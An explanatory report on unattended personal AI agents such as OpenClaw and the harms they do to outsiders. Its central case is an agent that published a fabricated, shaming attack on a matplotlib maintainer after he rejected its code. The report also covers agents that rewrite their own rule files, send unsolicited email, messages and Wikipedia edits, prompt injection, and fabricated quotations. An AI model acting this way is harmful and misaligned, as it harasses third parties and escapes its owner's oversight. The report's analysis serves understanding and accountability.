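# Harms to third parties from personal AI agents left running unattended

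## How a personal agent runs unattended and reaches strangers

A personal agent framework is software that connects a language model to one person's accounts, files and messaging apps so that the model can act for that person. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers messages, an agent built on such a framework can also send email, run commands and fill in web forms, even on a schedule while its owner (the person who set it up and keeps it running) is asleep. An agent is unattended when nobody reviews its actions before they take effect. In 2025 and 2026, unattended agents began to reach people who had not asked for them, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who run websites. Each incident raises the questions of who is responsible for the harm and whether the agent would have behaved better with a different language model.

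The best-known framework is OpenClaw, an open-source project that Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then complained about its trademark, and Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on January 27 and to OpenClaw three days later. Accounts that begin with the name Clawdbot, such as UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), leave out the first weeks. On February 14 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. By March 2 OpenClaw had 247,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (separate copies of the code)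 by August 26. These counts don't measure how many agents are running or how many run unattended. A forerunner, AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, split a goal into sub-tasks and worked through them with OpenAI's GPT-4, but it often got stuck in loops.

### One cycle, step by step

A message, a webhook (an automatic notification from another online service) or a cron job (a task set for a particular time) can start the agent. OpenClaw also wakes the agent at regular intervals, a feature called the heartbeat. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour when the owner connects to Anthropic's models with a login token, according to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. The heartbeat runs day and night unless the owner sets a time window, so an agent on the default settings can wake up to 48 times a day, and each run can last up to ten minutes.

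At each heartbeat, OpenClaw sends the model a fixed prompt with instructions to read HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist in the agent's folder, follow it strictly, not pick up old tasks from earlier chats, and reply with a set phrase if nothing needs attention. If the checklist is empty, OpenClaw skips the run to save the cost of calling the model, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

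The agent, as well as the owner, can schedule its future runs. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the standard instructions direct the model to create a cron job whenever work needs a later follow-up.

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so OpenClaw rebuilds the agent's context on every turn from plain-text files: operating rules (AGENTS.md), a description of the agent's character (SOUL.md), notes on the user and the available tools, the heartbeat checklist, and long-term memory (MEMORY.md). By default, it cuts off each file at 12,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000. The conversation history supplies recent events. Heartbeats run in the agent's main session by default, so they carry this history too. By OpenClaw's estimate, the full history is around 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a run that starts fresh.

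Of these files, SOUL.md has the most bearing on how an agent treats people. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting version, instructs the agent to have opinions and to be "resourceful before asking". One line protects outsiders fairly directly by instructing the agent to check before taking public or outbound actions that nobody asked for. The template also encourages the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is, and to tell the user when it does. OpenClaw reloads the file at the next ordinary turn, so a rewrite takes effect then and lasts until someone changes it back.

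All of this is text in a prompt. OpenClaw describes even the safety section of its own system prompt as advisory, meaning that it guides the model but enforces nothing, and the same must be true of SOUL.md. OpenClaw's guide to the file also offers a ready-made request that owners can paste into the chat, asking the agent to rewrite its own SOUL.md to hold strong opinions, call things out, swear where it fits, and drop any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. A rule about checking before public actions fits that description. The guide does warn that tone should suit public channels and that operating rules belong in AGENTS.md, which is sound advice if the owner follows it. When an agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent, OpenClaw passes on AGENTS.md and the tool notes but not SOUL.md, so the sub-agent doesn't receive the line about checking first unless someone has copied it.

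Hermes Agent, another framework, shares this design with OpenClaw. Its prompt also opens with a SOUL.md file, and a memory file follows later, according to Nous Research's *Prompt assembly*.

Once the context is in place, the framework calls the backend model, the language model that decides what to do next. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command, a browser or an email program. The framework carries out the request, feeds the result back, and calls the model again until the model stops asking for tools. OpenClaw's standard instructions tell the model to act at once on anything actionable, continue until the job is done or blocked, and recover from weak results.

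An agent reaches other people through the accounts its tools use, which may be the owner's or ones the agent set up. The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, reports in *OpenClaw AI Agents* that when its agents needed email, they installed and configured a bridge to the Proton Mail service and began sending, without anyone telling them how. The recipient sees a sender's name and address, with no indication of whether a human read the message first.

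Last, the agent writes down what happened. According to Bau Lab, it keeps daily log files and periodically moves whatever seems important from them into MEMORY.md. That file goes back into the prompt, so a mistaken belief about a stranger can also affect the next run.

### Where a person could step in

A person could catch a bad action when writing the checklist, after the model chooses a command but before the framework runs it, when a message is ready to send, or afterwards by reading the record. OpenClaw's main control can hold a command until the owner approves it, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* distinguishes five modes.

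| Mode | What OpenClaw does with a command | Does a person see it first? |
|---|---|---|
| deny | blocks it | nothing runs |
| allowlist | runs it if it is on the owner's list, blocks it otherwise | no |
| ask | runs it if it is on the list, asks the owner otherwise | only if it is off the list |
| auto | runs it if it is on the list; otherwise a reviewing step allows it once, refuses it or passes it to a person | sometimes |
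| full | runs it | no |

By default, an agent on the owner's machine has full permission to run commands, with approval prompts off. Commands are denied by default inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can touch, but OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, does not turn the sandbox on automatically. An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running commands without approval as "now the default", which suggests that it once was not. Agents from February 2026, including the one that published hostile text about a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, may have started out under stricter permissions, so today's defaults don't show what their owners chose.

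If an owner tightens the setting to "ask", an approval request that arrives at three in the morning goes unanswered and times out, and OpenClaw then refuses the command unless the owner has chosen a looser fallback. This is safer, but the agent can do little until the owner wakes up. Going back to "full" takes one short command, a preset that OpenClaw names "yolo". The software's developers face the same tradeoff. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to balance convenience for users against a default that is safe enough, and users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace.

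An approval can also cover more than the action the owner meant to allow. When an owner clicks "always allow" on a shell command in the current version, the approval covers only that exact command, with the same arguments, in the same folder. For tools on connected outside services, in runs that use OpenAI's Codex software, the same click covers the tool with any arguments. The documentation gives the example of a tool that publishes a page. An owner who clicks "always allow" for one harmless page has also approved every later page, whatever is on it.

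An agent cannot loosen its own approval settings through the tool that changes OpenClaw's configuration, because the tool refuses to alter them. But approvals exist to protect the machine the commands run on. Posting an insulting comment does not damage that machine, so an owner skimming approval requests for dangerous commands could easily approve it. Owners who want to limit where an agent writes have to use other controls, such as restricting its tools or listing the channels it may use. OpenClaw notes that owners can switch all of these off by design.

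Owners can review an unattended run afterward, but they can easily miss what happened. By default, OpenClaw does not deliver the final reply of a heartbeat run to any outside channel, and the chat history in its control panel hides the heartbeat prompts and the replies that report nothing to do, though the underlying transcript can still contain them. The delivery setting controls only the final reply, so it does not stop a tool from sending something during the run. An owner who never opens the transcript may first hear from the recipient that the agent sent an email.

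### Hosted and self-hosted models

OpenClaw runs on a computer that the owner controls or rents, but the backend model can run somewhere else. A hosted model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, runs on a provider's servers, and the framework sends each request over the internet. A self-hosted model has downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the owner runs it on a home machine or a rented server with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. UN University Campus Computing Centre presents the freedom to choose between hosted and self-hosted models, and to swap any component, as central to the project.

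The difference affects who can watch the agent and who can intervene. Every call to a hosted model carries the assembled prompt, so the provider receives SOUL.md, the memory file, the recent conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. The provider can decline a request or cut off the account. But when the agent requests an angry post, the provider may have no way to tell whether the owner asked for it, or whether anyone will read it before it goes up. Cutting off access also stops the agent only until the owner switches it to another model.

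When a model is self-hosted, its developer receives no requests and cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The companies that can still intervene are the one renting out the server, if there is one, and the services where the agent has accounts. An email provider or code-hosting site can suspend the agent's account whatever model it runs on, but sees only the agent's actions, not the text that led to them.

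A model's name does not always show which arrangement applies. Some of Bau Lab's agents run on Claude and others on Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download but which companies also offer as a hosted service. An owner can also assign a separate model to the heartbeat, so the model that holds the daytime conversation may have had no part in what happened overnight. To save money, OpenClaw suggests using a cheap model for the heartbeat, and gives the example of a very small Llama model run locally through Ollama. A heartbeat can also leave the main session on the cheaper model, a problem covered in OpenClaw's troubleshooting advice. Anyone comparing how models behave in real incidents has to establish which one was running at the time, and an owner's recollection may not be enough.

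### Third parties and the evidence about them

A third party is anyone who is affected by an agent but neither runs it nor agreed to deal with it. Third-party harms include lost working time, a damaged reputation, and the bill for serving automated web requests. An agent that deletes its owner's inbox also does harm, perhaps a great deal, but the owner, unlike a third party, chose the software and could have changed its permissions. Some incidents harm both, such as a leaked mailbox, which exposes the owner and everyone who ever wrote to them.

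Third parties are people who have not agreed to deal with an agent, and they need not be strangers. One of the Bau Lab's agents, Mira, began by emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop, according to an introduction that the agent or its human collaborators wrote. The recipients were the owner's colleagues and the harm was slight, but they had not agreed to receive the emails. OpenClaw's maintainers, who review and accept changes to the project, are in a different position because they welcome contributions that people prepare with agents. The same contribution sent to a project that refuses them takes up a volunteer's time without their agreement. Moltbook, a forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026 for AI agents to post on while people watch, is mostly outside the definition because everyone there expects agents. It is also poor evidence of what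 unattended agents do, since reporters found that people had directed or staged many of its best-known posts.

Each kind of evidence on third-party harm has a characteristic weakness. Case reports give the most detail, but they usually come from one of the parties, and the dramatic ones spread most widely. Counts of pull requests, the proposed code changes that maintainers must review, cover many projects but seldom show whether a person looked at the code before it went out. Traffic logs measure the load on a website well, but they identify the software behind a request mostly by a label that the software supplies. Experiments can change the model and hold everything else fixed, but the stranger is usually simulated. Legal and conceptual analysis has few decided cases to work from and relies mostly on analogy.

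## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published an attack on him by name. Most of what outsiders know comes from *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts Shambaugh wrote as the facts came in, and from the agent's own blog. The agent's owner came forward anonymously after six days. The order of events is fairly certain because most of them happened in public on GitHub and the two blogs, but outsiders can't be certain whether the owner asked for the attack.

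### From the pull request to the shutdown

The code change was small. Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could build certain arrays of numbers faster by calling a different function in NumPy, the Python library it uses for numerical work. He measured the gain, described the fix in an issue (an entry in the project's public to-do list) and tagged it "good first issue" to reserve it for newcomers. Shambaugh explains in his second post that this took him longer than making the change would have. Matplotlib's maintainers set such tasks aside so that beginners can learn how the project works by doing something useful with little at stake.

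MJ Rathbun took up the issue and implemented Shambaugh's idea. According to the agent's log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it wrote a script to check where the swap was safe, changed three files and submitted pull request 31132. The old function is slow because it interleaves its inputs in memory. The new one copies each input in a single block, then transposes the result without moving the data again. The agent claimed that the change cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, a saving of about seven millionths of a second.

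Shambaugh closed the request with a comment that the issue was for human contributors. He explains in his first post (copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*) that matplotlib accepts new code only when a human in the loop can show that they understand it. The request's author was not hard to identify as an agent. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a daily link blog, called the request clearly AI-generated and pointed to the crustacean emoji on the account's profile.

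After further discussion, the maintainers decided that they would not have merged the change from anyone, because the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine. A reader who signs as John fairly objected under Shambaugh's second post that a human beginner would then have wasted time on the issue too. The agent was also right on one narrow point, that Shambaugh had closed the request because of who sent it, without a technical review.

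Within two hours of submitting the code, by its own account, the agent had looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile, searched matplotlib for his earlier contributions, written a post about him, published it on its website and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The post, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long and mainly accused him of hypocrisy. The agent had found at least seven performance improvements by Shambaugh that matplotlib had merged, one of them a 25% speed-up, and it compared that figure with its own 36%.

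The agent then claimed that Shambaugh had acted because he felt threatened, and it made up thoughts for him, including "If an AI can do this, what's my value?" It accused him of prejudice and of protecting a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also ignored context, presented invented details as fact, and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this".

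In its log, the agent put all this under the heading "Counterattack". It listed lessons about using research as a weapon and about fighting back. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, to consider appealing to the other maintainers, and to document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. The log is decent evidence of what the agent did, since GitHub's records can confirm most of the steps, but a language model wrote it after the event, so it is much weaker evidence of why the agent did it.

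Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post but that the appropriate emotional response was terror, and he connected the episode to tests at Anthropic in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The word then appeared in headlines such as Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*. It does not quite fit, because a blackmailer threatens to publish something unless the victim gives in, and this agent published at once without offering to hold anything back. The agent did try to shame him into accepting its code, which is still bad.

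The agent later posted an apology. Shambaugh's activity data show that it did so during the same stretch of work as the attack, at most 51 hours later. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code changes to other projects and blogging about them.

Nobody had yet claimed the agent. Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs, and to prove it by posting an agreed key from one of the agent's accounts. Around February 17, six days after the attack, the owner published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The agent published a last post about its configuration, *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*, and its GitHub account was inactive by the day before Shambaugh's fourth post.

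### How the owner ran it

The owner described the project as a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to Shambaugh's fourth post, the agent ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) isolated from the owner's real one and had its own accounts, so that it could not leak the owner's personal data. The owner also switched between models from several providers, so no one company saw everything the agent did.

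These precautions protected the owner but did not limit what the agent could write about other people. The separate accounts also made it harder for those people to find out whose agent it was.

The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in science-related projects and open pull requests. The owner told it to create and manage its own scheduled tasks, which would use GitHub's command-line program to check for mentions, look for new projects, copy them, change the code, submit the changes and respond to issues. The owner also told it to set up a website and blog frequently about its work, including its dealings with others on GitHub, because reading a blog was more convenient than receiving messages.

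That last instruction partly explains the attack. The agent had a standing order to write publicly about what happened to it on GitHub, and somebody had just closed its pull request. It needed no further prompting to publish something about the closure, though the order didn't call for insults.

The owner supervised the agent through messages of five to ten words, and gave examples such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on a pull request, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The owner would probably have been just as impatient with a prompt to approve each public comment.

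The owner denied instructing the agent to attack Shambaugh, telling it what to say, or reading the post before it went up. The second denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, lacks the word "not", presumably by accident. When the agent passed on the hostile reactions to its pull request comment, the owner replied only "you should act more professional". The owner did not explain why the agent then kept running for the rest of the six days.

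A GitHub comment the agent left before its owner came forward partly matches the owner's account. The agent wrote that after the matplotlib incident it had been told to work out issues with maintainers and not "waste tokens arguing". The timing agrees, but the wording of the guidance does not, and the agent named itself as its own deployer. Shambaugh thought the comment seemed confused and advised against putting much weight on it.

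### The personality file

The owner also published the agent's SOUL.md. The agent's last post contains the same text without the final few lines. The table compares the published file with OpenClaw's default, both as Shambaugh quoted it in February and as the project publishes it now.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
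| Opinions | have opinions | have strong opinions, stop hedging, commit to a view |
| Asking for help | be resourceful before asking | work it out first, then ask if stuck |
| Opposition | no such line | "Don't stand down"; don't let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" |
| Public actions | check first if nobody asked for them | no such line; beyond rudeness and private information, "Everything else is fair game" |
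| Changes to the file | update it, and tell the user | the same |

The most important difference for a third party is that Rathbun's file lacks the line about public actions and gives broad permission instead. That line would clearly cover publishing an essay about a stranger.

Shambaugh puts more weight on the lines about strong opinions, calling things out and free speech, which he thinks make the attack easy to understand. He was also struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt to defeat its safety training, and there was no sign of one. He quotes a blogger called Theahura, who described the configuration as very tame.

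The file explains less than it first appears to, however. It also contains "Charm over cruelty", and its first instruction under the heading "The Only Real Rule" is "Don't be an asshole", which the attack violated. If the agent had accepted the closure politely, a reader could have cited the same file to explain that response. Nobody can tell from a single incident which lines influenced the model, or whether it would have written the same thing with the default file.

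It is also unclear who wrote the lines. The owner said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech had appeared or changed. The agent could have made such changes alone, since the file contains an invitation to do so, and Bau Lab points out that edits take effect without a compiling or release step.

Suppose the agent read arguments about free speech on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents where its owner said it had spent some time early on. It might add a line supporting free speech to the file. From the next wake-up, it would treat that line the same as anything the owner had written, and later edits would build on it. After enough edits, the file could be very different from the original, even if no single change looked drastic. Shambaugh likens this to a random walk steered by the starting text and the agent's surroundings.

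The file tells the agent to inform its user of any change, and Shambaugh counts this as a reason to think the owner knew. It is a weak reason, because nothing enforces the instruction and an owner who preferred reading a blog to receiving messages could easily have missed the notice.

Shambaugh also points out that "Your a scientific programming God!" and a line about the "1st ammendment" have human spelling mistakes, while many of the other lines resemble AI prose. OpenClaw's guide includes a ready-made request that has the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md, which would produce the same mixture. Rathbun's file closely matches what that request asks for, including the swearing, and the request's instruction to drop handbook-style rules would explain why the line about public actions is missing. If a version of the request was already circulating that February, the owner could have made most of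 the changes with one message and never read the result. This is a guess, and the owner did not mention doing so.

The published file may also differ from the one the agent was using on February 11. Shambaugh had asked for the document's history, but the owner supplied only one version, days later. In the meantime the agent was still running, with permission to rewrite itself, and many strangers were writing to it. Kim Bruning, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, reported that the agent's blog and code repository had received many attempts at prompt injection, which is text designed to make a model obey whoever wrote it. Other lines could have been added or removed in those six days.

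### What the activity record can establish

The agent was publishing without much oversight before it contacted matplotlib. On February 9, two days before the attack, it posted *Today's Topic* (Rathbun, 2026), an unfilled template with placeholders for the subject, the main point and the code example, followed by a promise of more daily updates. Anyone who had read it first would surely have stopped it. The post fits the owner's claim not to have reviewed posts, and the owner had no reason at that time to stage anything about Shambaugh, though one careless post does not prove that nobody read the next one.

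Shambaugh asked readers to help work out how the account behaved. Robert Lehmann sent a spreadsheet and a method for extracting its activity from GitHub, which Shambaugh built on to publish a fuller dataset online. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening, February 10, to Friday morning, February 13. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour period.

People do not work at regular intervals through three nights, so some kind of program was running the account. Shambaugh calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software wrote and posted the text without a person at the keyboard, but not that nobody asked for the attack. A private message from the owner in the eighth hour would have left no trace on GitHub, and the agent would have carried it out with the same commands at the same pace.

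Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have hinted at when its owner was awake. But much of that activity was replies to other people, so he suspected that the plot mostly reflected when American users were online.

The writing style is a second kind of clue. The agent's posts are full of em-dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions, lists and headings, and their intensity never varies. The owner's statement has spelling errors and a distinct voice, and it tends to wander. The owner's apostrophes are curly, which suggests a word processor, while the agent's are the plain kind that programmers type. The apostrophes have to be compared in the source files because the agent's published pages also show curly ones, which website software commonly substitutes for plain ones.

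Shambaugh also points out that the agent gathered a wide range of material about him and published posts of around a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts contained plain factual errors of the kind language models make.

The speed and the differences in style both indicate that the owner did not type the attack. They have little bearing on whether the owner requested it, since a model writes much the same way with or without a request.

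### Three explanations and their odds

In his fourth post, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval from its owner. He gives a 20% chance that the owner directed the attack, or saw it happening and approved, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI, either writing the post unaided or prompting a chatbot by hand. These figures are his personal judgement, and he lists evidence for each explanation, as well as evidence against the one he favours.

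He gives two arguments that a human was posing as the agent. No agent had made this type of attack before, and researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from humans masquerading as bots, though it is unclear how many of those had prompted an agent. The activity record is strong evidence against a human impostor, who would have had to fake three nights of regular work or automate it, in which case there was an agent after all. A 5% chance that it was a human seems about right and might be too high.

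Without that possibility, the odds are 75 to 20, or nearly four to one, that the agent acted alone rather than under orders. The forensic evidence cannot explain that ratio, because an agent under orders would have left the same public trail. The ratio must rest on the owner's claims and on arguments about motive.

Some of those arguments are reasonable. There was little reason to expect a quarrel over a pull request to go viral, so it would have been an odd way for the owner to seek attention. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling. The owner eventually came forward, though staying silent would have been easier.

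Shambaugh also argues that the owner was probably absent, since the attack stayed up after the apology. But according to the owner's statement, the agent had reported the bad reactions and the owner had told it to be more professional. Whenever that message was sent, the owner knew by then that something had gone wrong and could have had the post removed. Leaving it up looks more like indifference than absence, and Shambaugh suspects that the owner was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

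One reason to suspect that a person directed the attack is that the denials come from an anonymous owner, who offered only a half-hearted apology after six days. The statement and the SOUL.md inside it could be made up. The owner could message the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and excitement about OpenClaw gave people a reason to exaggerate how independent their agents were. Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and its price rose and collapsed. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the owner were more likely responsible for the coin.

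Readers of his blog added to the sceptical case. One who signs as Évelyne thought the attack differed too sharply from the agent's other posts in tone and concerns, and suggested that the owner was playing a character. On her account, a person who identifies with an invented AI programmer would feel hurt when a project rejects the character for being an AI, and could retaliate through it with a single prompt. Another reader, who signs as ag, argued that the owner need not have requested a hit piece, which a model might refuse to write, because asking for an emotional response to discrimination would have been enough.

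The argument from tone is the weaker of the two. A model's tone follows its prompt, and a prompt that combined a rejection for being an AI with the order not to stand down could have produced the same jump. The agent also logged the attack in the format of a coding diary, with commands, next steps and obstacles, including a broken link that it had to delete and repost. Shambaugh's closing comment had cited the agent's website as showing that it was an AI, and a third reader, snickerbockers, suggested that the agent answered with a blog post for that reason. Ag's suggestion is harder to dismiss, because such a request would have gone through a private channel that no outsider has seen.

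Shambaugh describes two ways an agent acting autonomously could have ended up with a combative SOUL.md. The owner could have written it that way, or the agent could have gradually made it combative through its own edits. He does not give separate odds and thinks the truth lies in between, with the owner writing some lines at the start and the agent adding others. The difference affects how predictable the attack was. An owner who writes "Don't stand down" and then leaves the agent unattended has at least some warning of what might follow. If the agent added the line, the owner's fault is leaving it to run for so long without looking at the file.

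Shambaugh maintains that the exact scenario doesn't matter much, since personalised harassment is now easy, effective and hard to trace in any of them. That is largely true for future victims. Ag disagreed, arguing that blurring the line between scenarios lets people pass off deliberate bad behaviour as a machine's innocent error. The objection is a strong one when deciding who should answer for this particular post. An owner who asked for it used the agent to harass someone, while an owner who didn't had still let a program deal with strangers unsupervised and told it not to ask questions. Both are to blame, but for different things, and the law may treat them differently.

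News coverage has tended to understate the doubt about whether the post was planned. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reported that Shambaugh believes the owner's claim that it was unplanned. He does think the claim is likely true, but he gives it a one in four chance of being false.

The owner has proved control of the agent's blog, by publishing the statement there, and very little else. The following rest on the owner's word alone:

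- the virtual machine, the mix of models and the time on Moltbook
- the content of the private messages to the agent
- the claim that nobody ordered the attack or read it beforehand

The same SOUL.md appears in the owner's statement and the agent's last post, but this proves little because both were on a blog the owner could write to. Other parts of the owner's account have some independent support. The agent's regular activity fits scheduled tasks, its log mentions the GitHub program and kind of website the owner described, and the unfilled template fits an owner who didn't check posts. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub. An unaltered session transcript from February 11 would show whether the owner sent any message before the attack, but the owner's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, doesn't include a transcript.

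### What the attack did

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent. In a LinkedIn post that Slashdot quoted, he said people had read his own account more than 150,000 times. The estimate is his impression, and some commenters were not human. For example, an OpenClaw agent called Ember left a long, sympathetic comment under his second post, with its owner's help.

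Shambaugh noticed that support for the agent generally appeared where someone had linked directly to its blog, and was much less common where readers had started from his post or the full GitHub thread. Readers who saw the attack first got a coherent story about an insecure gatekeeper. Checking it would have meant reading a long technical discussion, and he does not blame them for not doing so.

The immediate harm to the maintainer was the hours he spent on the day of the attack drafting a response, hoping to get the facts out before the agent's version spread. He believes he was unusually well prepared. He had used AI coding agents and knew at once that one had written the attack, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive person might come after him. He had already removed his details from data brokers' lists and frozen his credit reports. He wrote that his response had worked, at least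 for now, but that "the next thousand people won't be ready."

He had also wondered what other AI systems would make of the attack when they came across it. Within days, Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the case that quoted him saying things he had never written, including a warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". Nobody from Ars had contacted him. His blog blocks AI systems from collecting its text, so he guessed that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotations and that the chatbot, unable to open the page, had made some up.

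Ars took the article down and then admitted in a brief statement that AI had generated the quotations. Its senior AI reporter apologised and accepted responsibility. More than 1,300 comments followed. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working, since readers knew which publication and which reporter to be angry with. He had nobody to complain to about the agent at the time, so he called for a way to identify agents and trace them to their owners.

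In its retraction notice, Ars said the story had not met its standards but did not specify that only the quotations were false, and some readers concluded that the attack itself was in doubt. The maintainer asked Ars to restore the article's text and explain exactly why it had retracted the story.

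## Other reported cases: unsolicited emails, messages and profiles

The agent that attacked Shambaugh was one of several that reached strangers between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. Others sent sales emails, flooded a couple with text messages, made a dating profile, wrote encyclopedia articles and thanked famous programmers on Christmas Day. The important facts in each case are what the owner asked for, what the agent did, whom it affected, who can confirm the story and how it ended. The owner's instructions are usually the hardest to establish. Only the AI Village, a public experiment, published both its instructions and full transcripts.

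### Kai Gritun's pull requests and sales emails

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, received an email from a sender called Kai Gritun. The sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw, and wanted to contribute to important projects, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The case was publicised by Lawson's employer, Socket, which sells security tools to developers.

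The account had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories (code projects) in two weeks, and maintainers had merged some of them. It disclosed that it was an AI in the emails it sent maintainers to sell services, but not on GitHub.

The requests averaged seven a day, but almost every one went to a different project, so each maintainer saw a single request that looked like any other. Those who reviewed the code could not choose whether to spend time on an agent's work.

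Socket's larger worry was "reputation farming", in which an account collects accepted contributions to gain maintainers' trust. Someone could later use that trust to carry out a supply chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that many other programs depend on. This is a reasonable warning about what such an account could do, but an honest contributor would also accumulate merged fixes.

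It is unclear who ran the account, what they asked for, or whether they read the code before it went out. The pace suggests automation. The agent also described itself as autonomous, but that is weaker evidence because it was part of the sales pitch.

### The iMessage flood

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw at the end of January. He had it compile a news digest and send it to his inbox at 5:30 every morning. After he gave the agent access to Apple's iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, he told Bloomberg (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026).

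The story relies on Boyd's account, and Bloomberg did not report what the messages said, how many contacts received them or which model the agent was using. The model could have triggered the messages, or a fault in the software that connects OpenClaw to iMessage could have kept sending them automatically. Boyd blamed the software, which he called half-baked, and added his own security patches to OpenClaw's code. If he was right, a different model might not have prevented the messages.

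Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that the project was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He blamed the main security breaches on users not reading the guidelines, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of the full Bloomberg story. This is not a convincing answer to Boyd, who was skilled enough to patch the code himself, and it doesn't address his contacts, who had no reason to read guidelines for software they weren't using.

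In the same story, Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer warned that OpenClaw combines access to private data, the ability to communicate externally and exposure to untrusted content. Security researchers call this the "lethal trifecta" because an attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent send out the private data. Boyd's story doesn't mention an attacker. The agent's access to his contacts and ability to send messages were enough to cause the harm.

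### Two dating profiles

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to see what it could do. The agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, and began screening candidates. Luo had not expected this, and told the news agency AFP that the profile did not show who he really was. AFP's story, published in The Star as *Hot bots* (2026), quotes the profile's flattering description of him.

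The agent arguably did what Luo asked, since a dating site is a platform, but it guessed poorly at what he wanted, and a person would probably have checked first. Most of the harm fell on Luo. Any matches would have been third parties misled about who he was, but he had none when AFP spoke to him.

AFP found photos of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, on the profile of "June Wu", the third "most wanted" on the site. Chong had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She said she felt very vulnerable and wanted the profile taken down. AFP contacted X and Nectar AI, which created this version of the site, but neither responded.

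A person, rather than an agent acting alone, probably chose to use her photos. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a human had likely linked an agent to a fake X account that used them. He pointed out that the site limits agents to swiping, matching, messaging and tipping. If he is right, this was ordinary impersonation, though the agent could then have flirted with strangers while posing as her, without the impersonator's help.

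### The agent that wrote for Wikipedia

In the first week of March, a new Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist began writing about AI safety and forecasting, and created several articles. The bot ran on OpenClaw with Claude and belonged to Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial modelling company. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material and that the bot could probably do a decent job of adding it. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) adds that he told the bot to contribute to articles it found interesting.

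The agent, TomWikiAssist (2026), gave much the same account in *The Interrogation*, writing that Jacobs set a general direction, that it chose the articles, and that he did not review the edits before they went live.

Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a note to its user page taking responsibility for checking its sources. Wikipedia already banned AI from writing new articles from scratch, and nobody had got approval for the account to run as a bot. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

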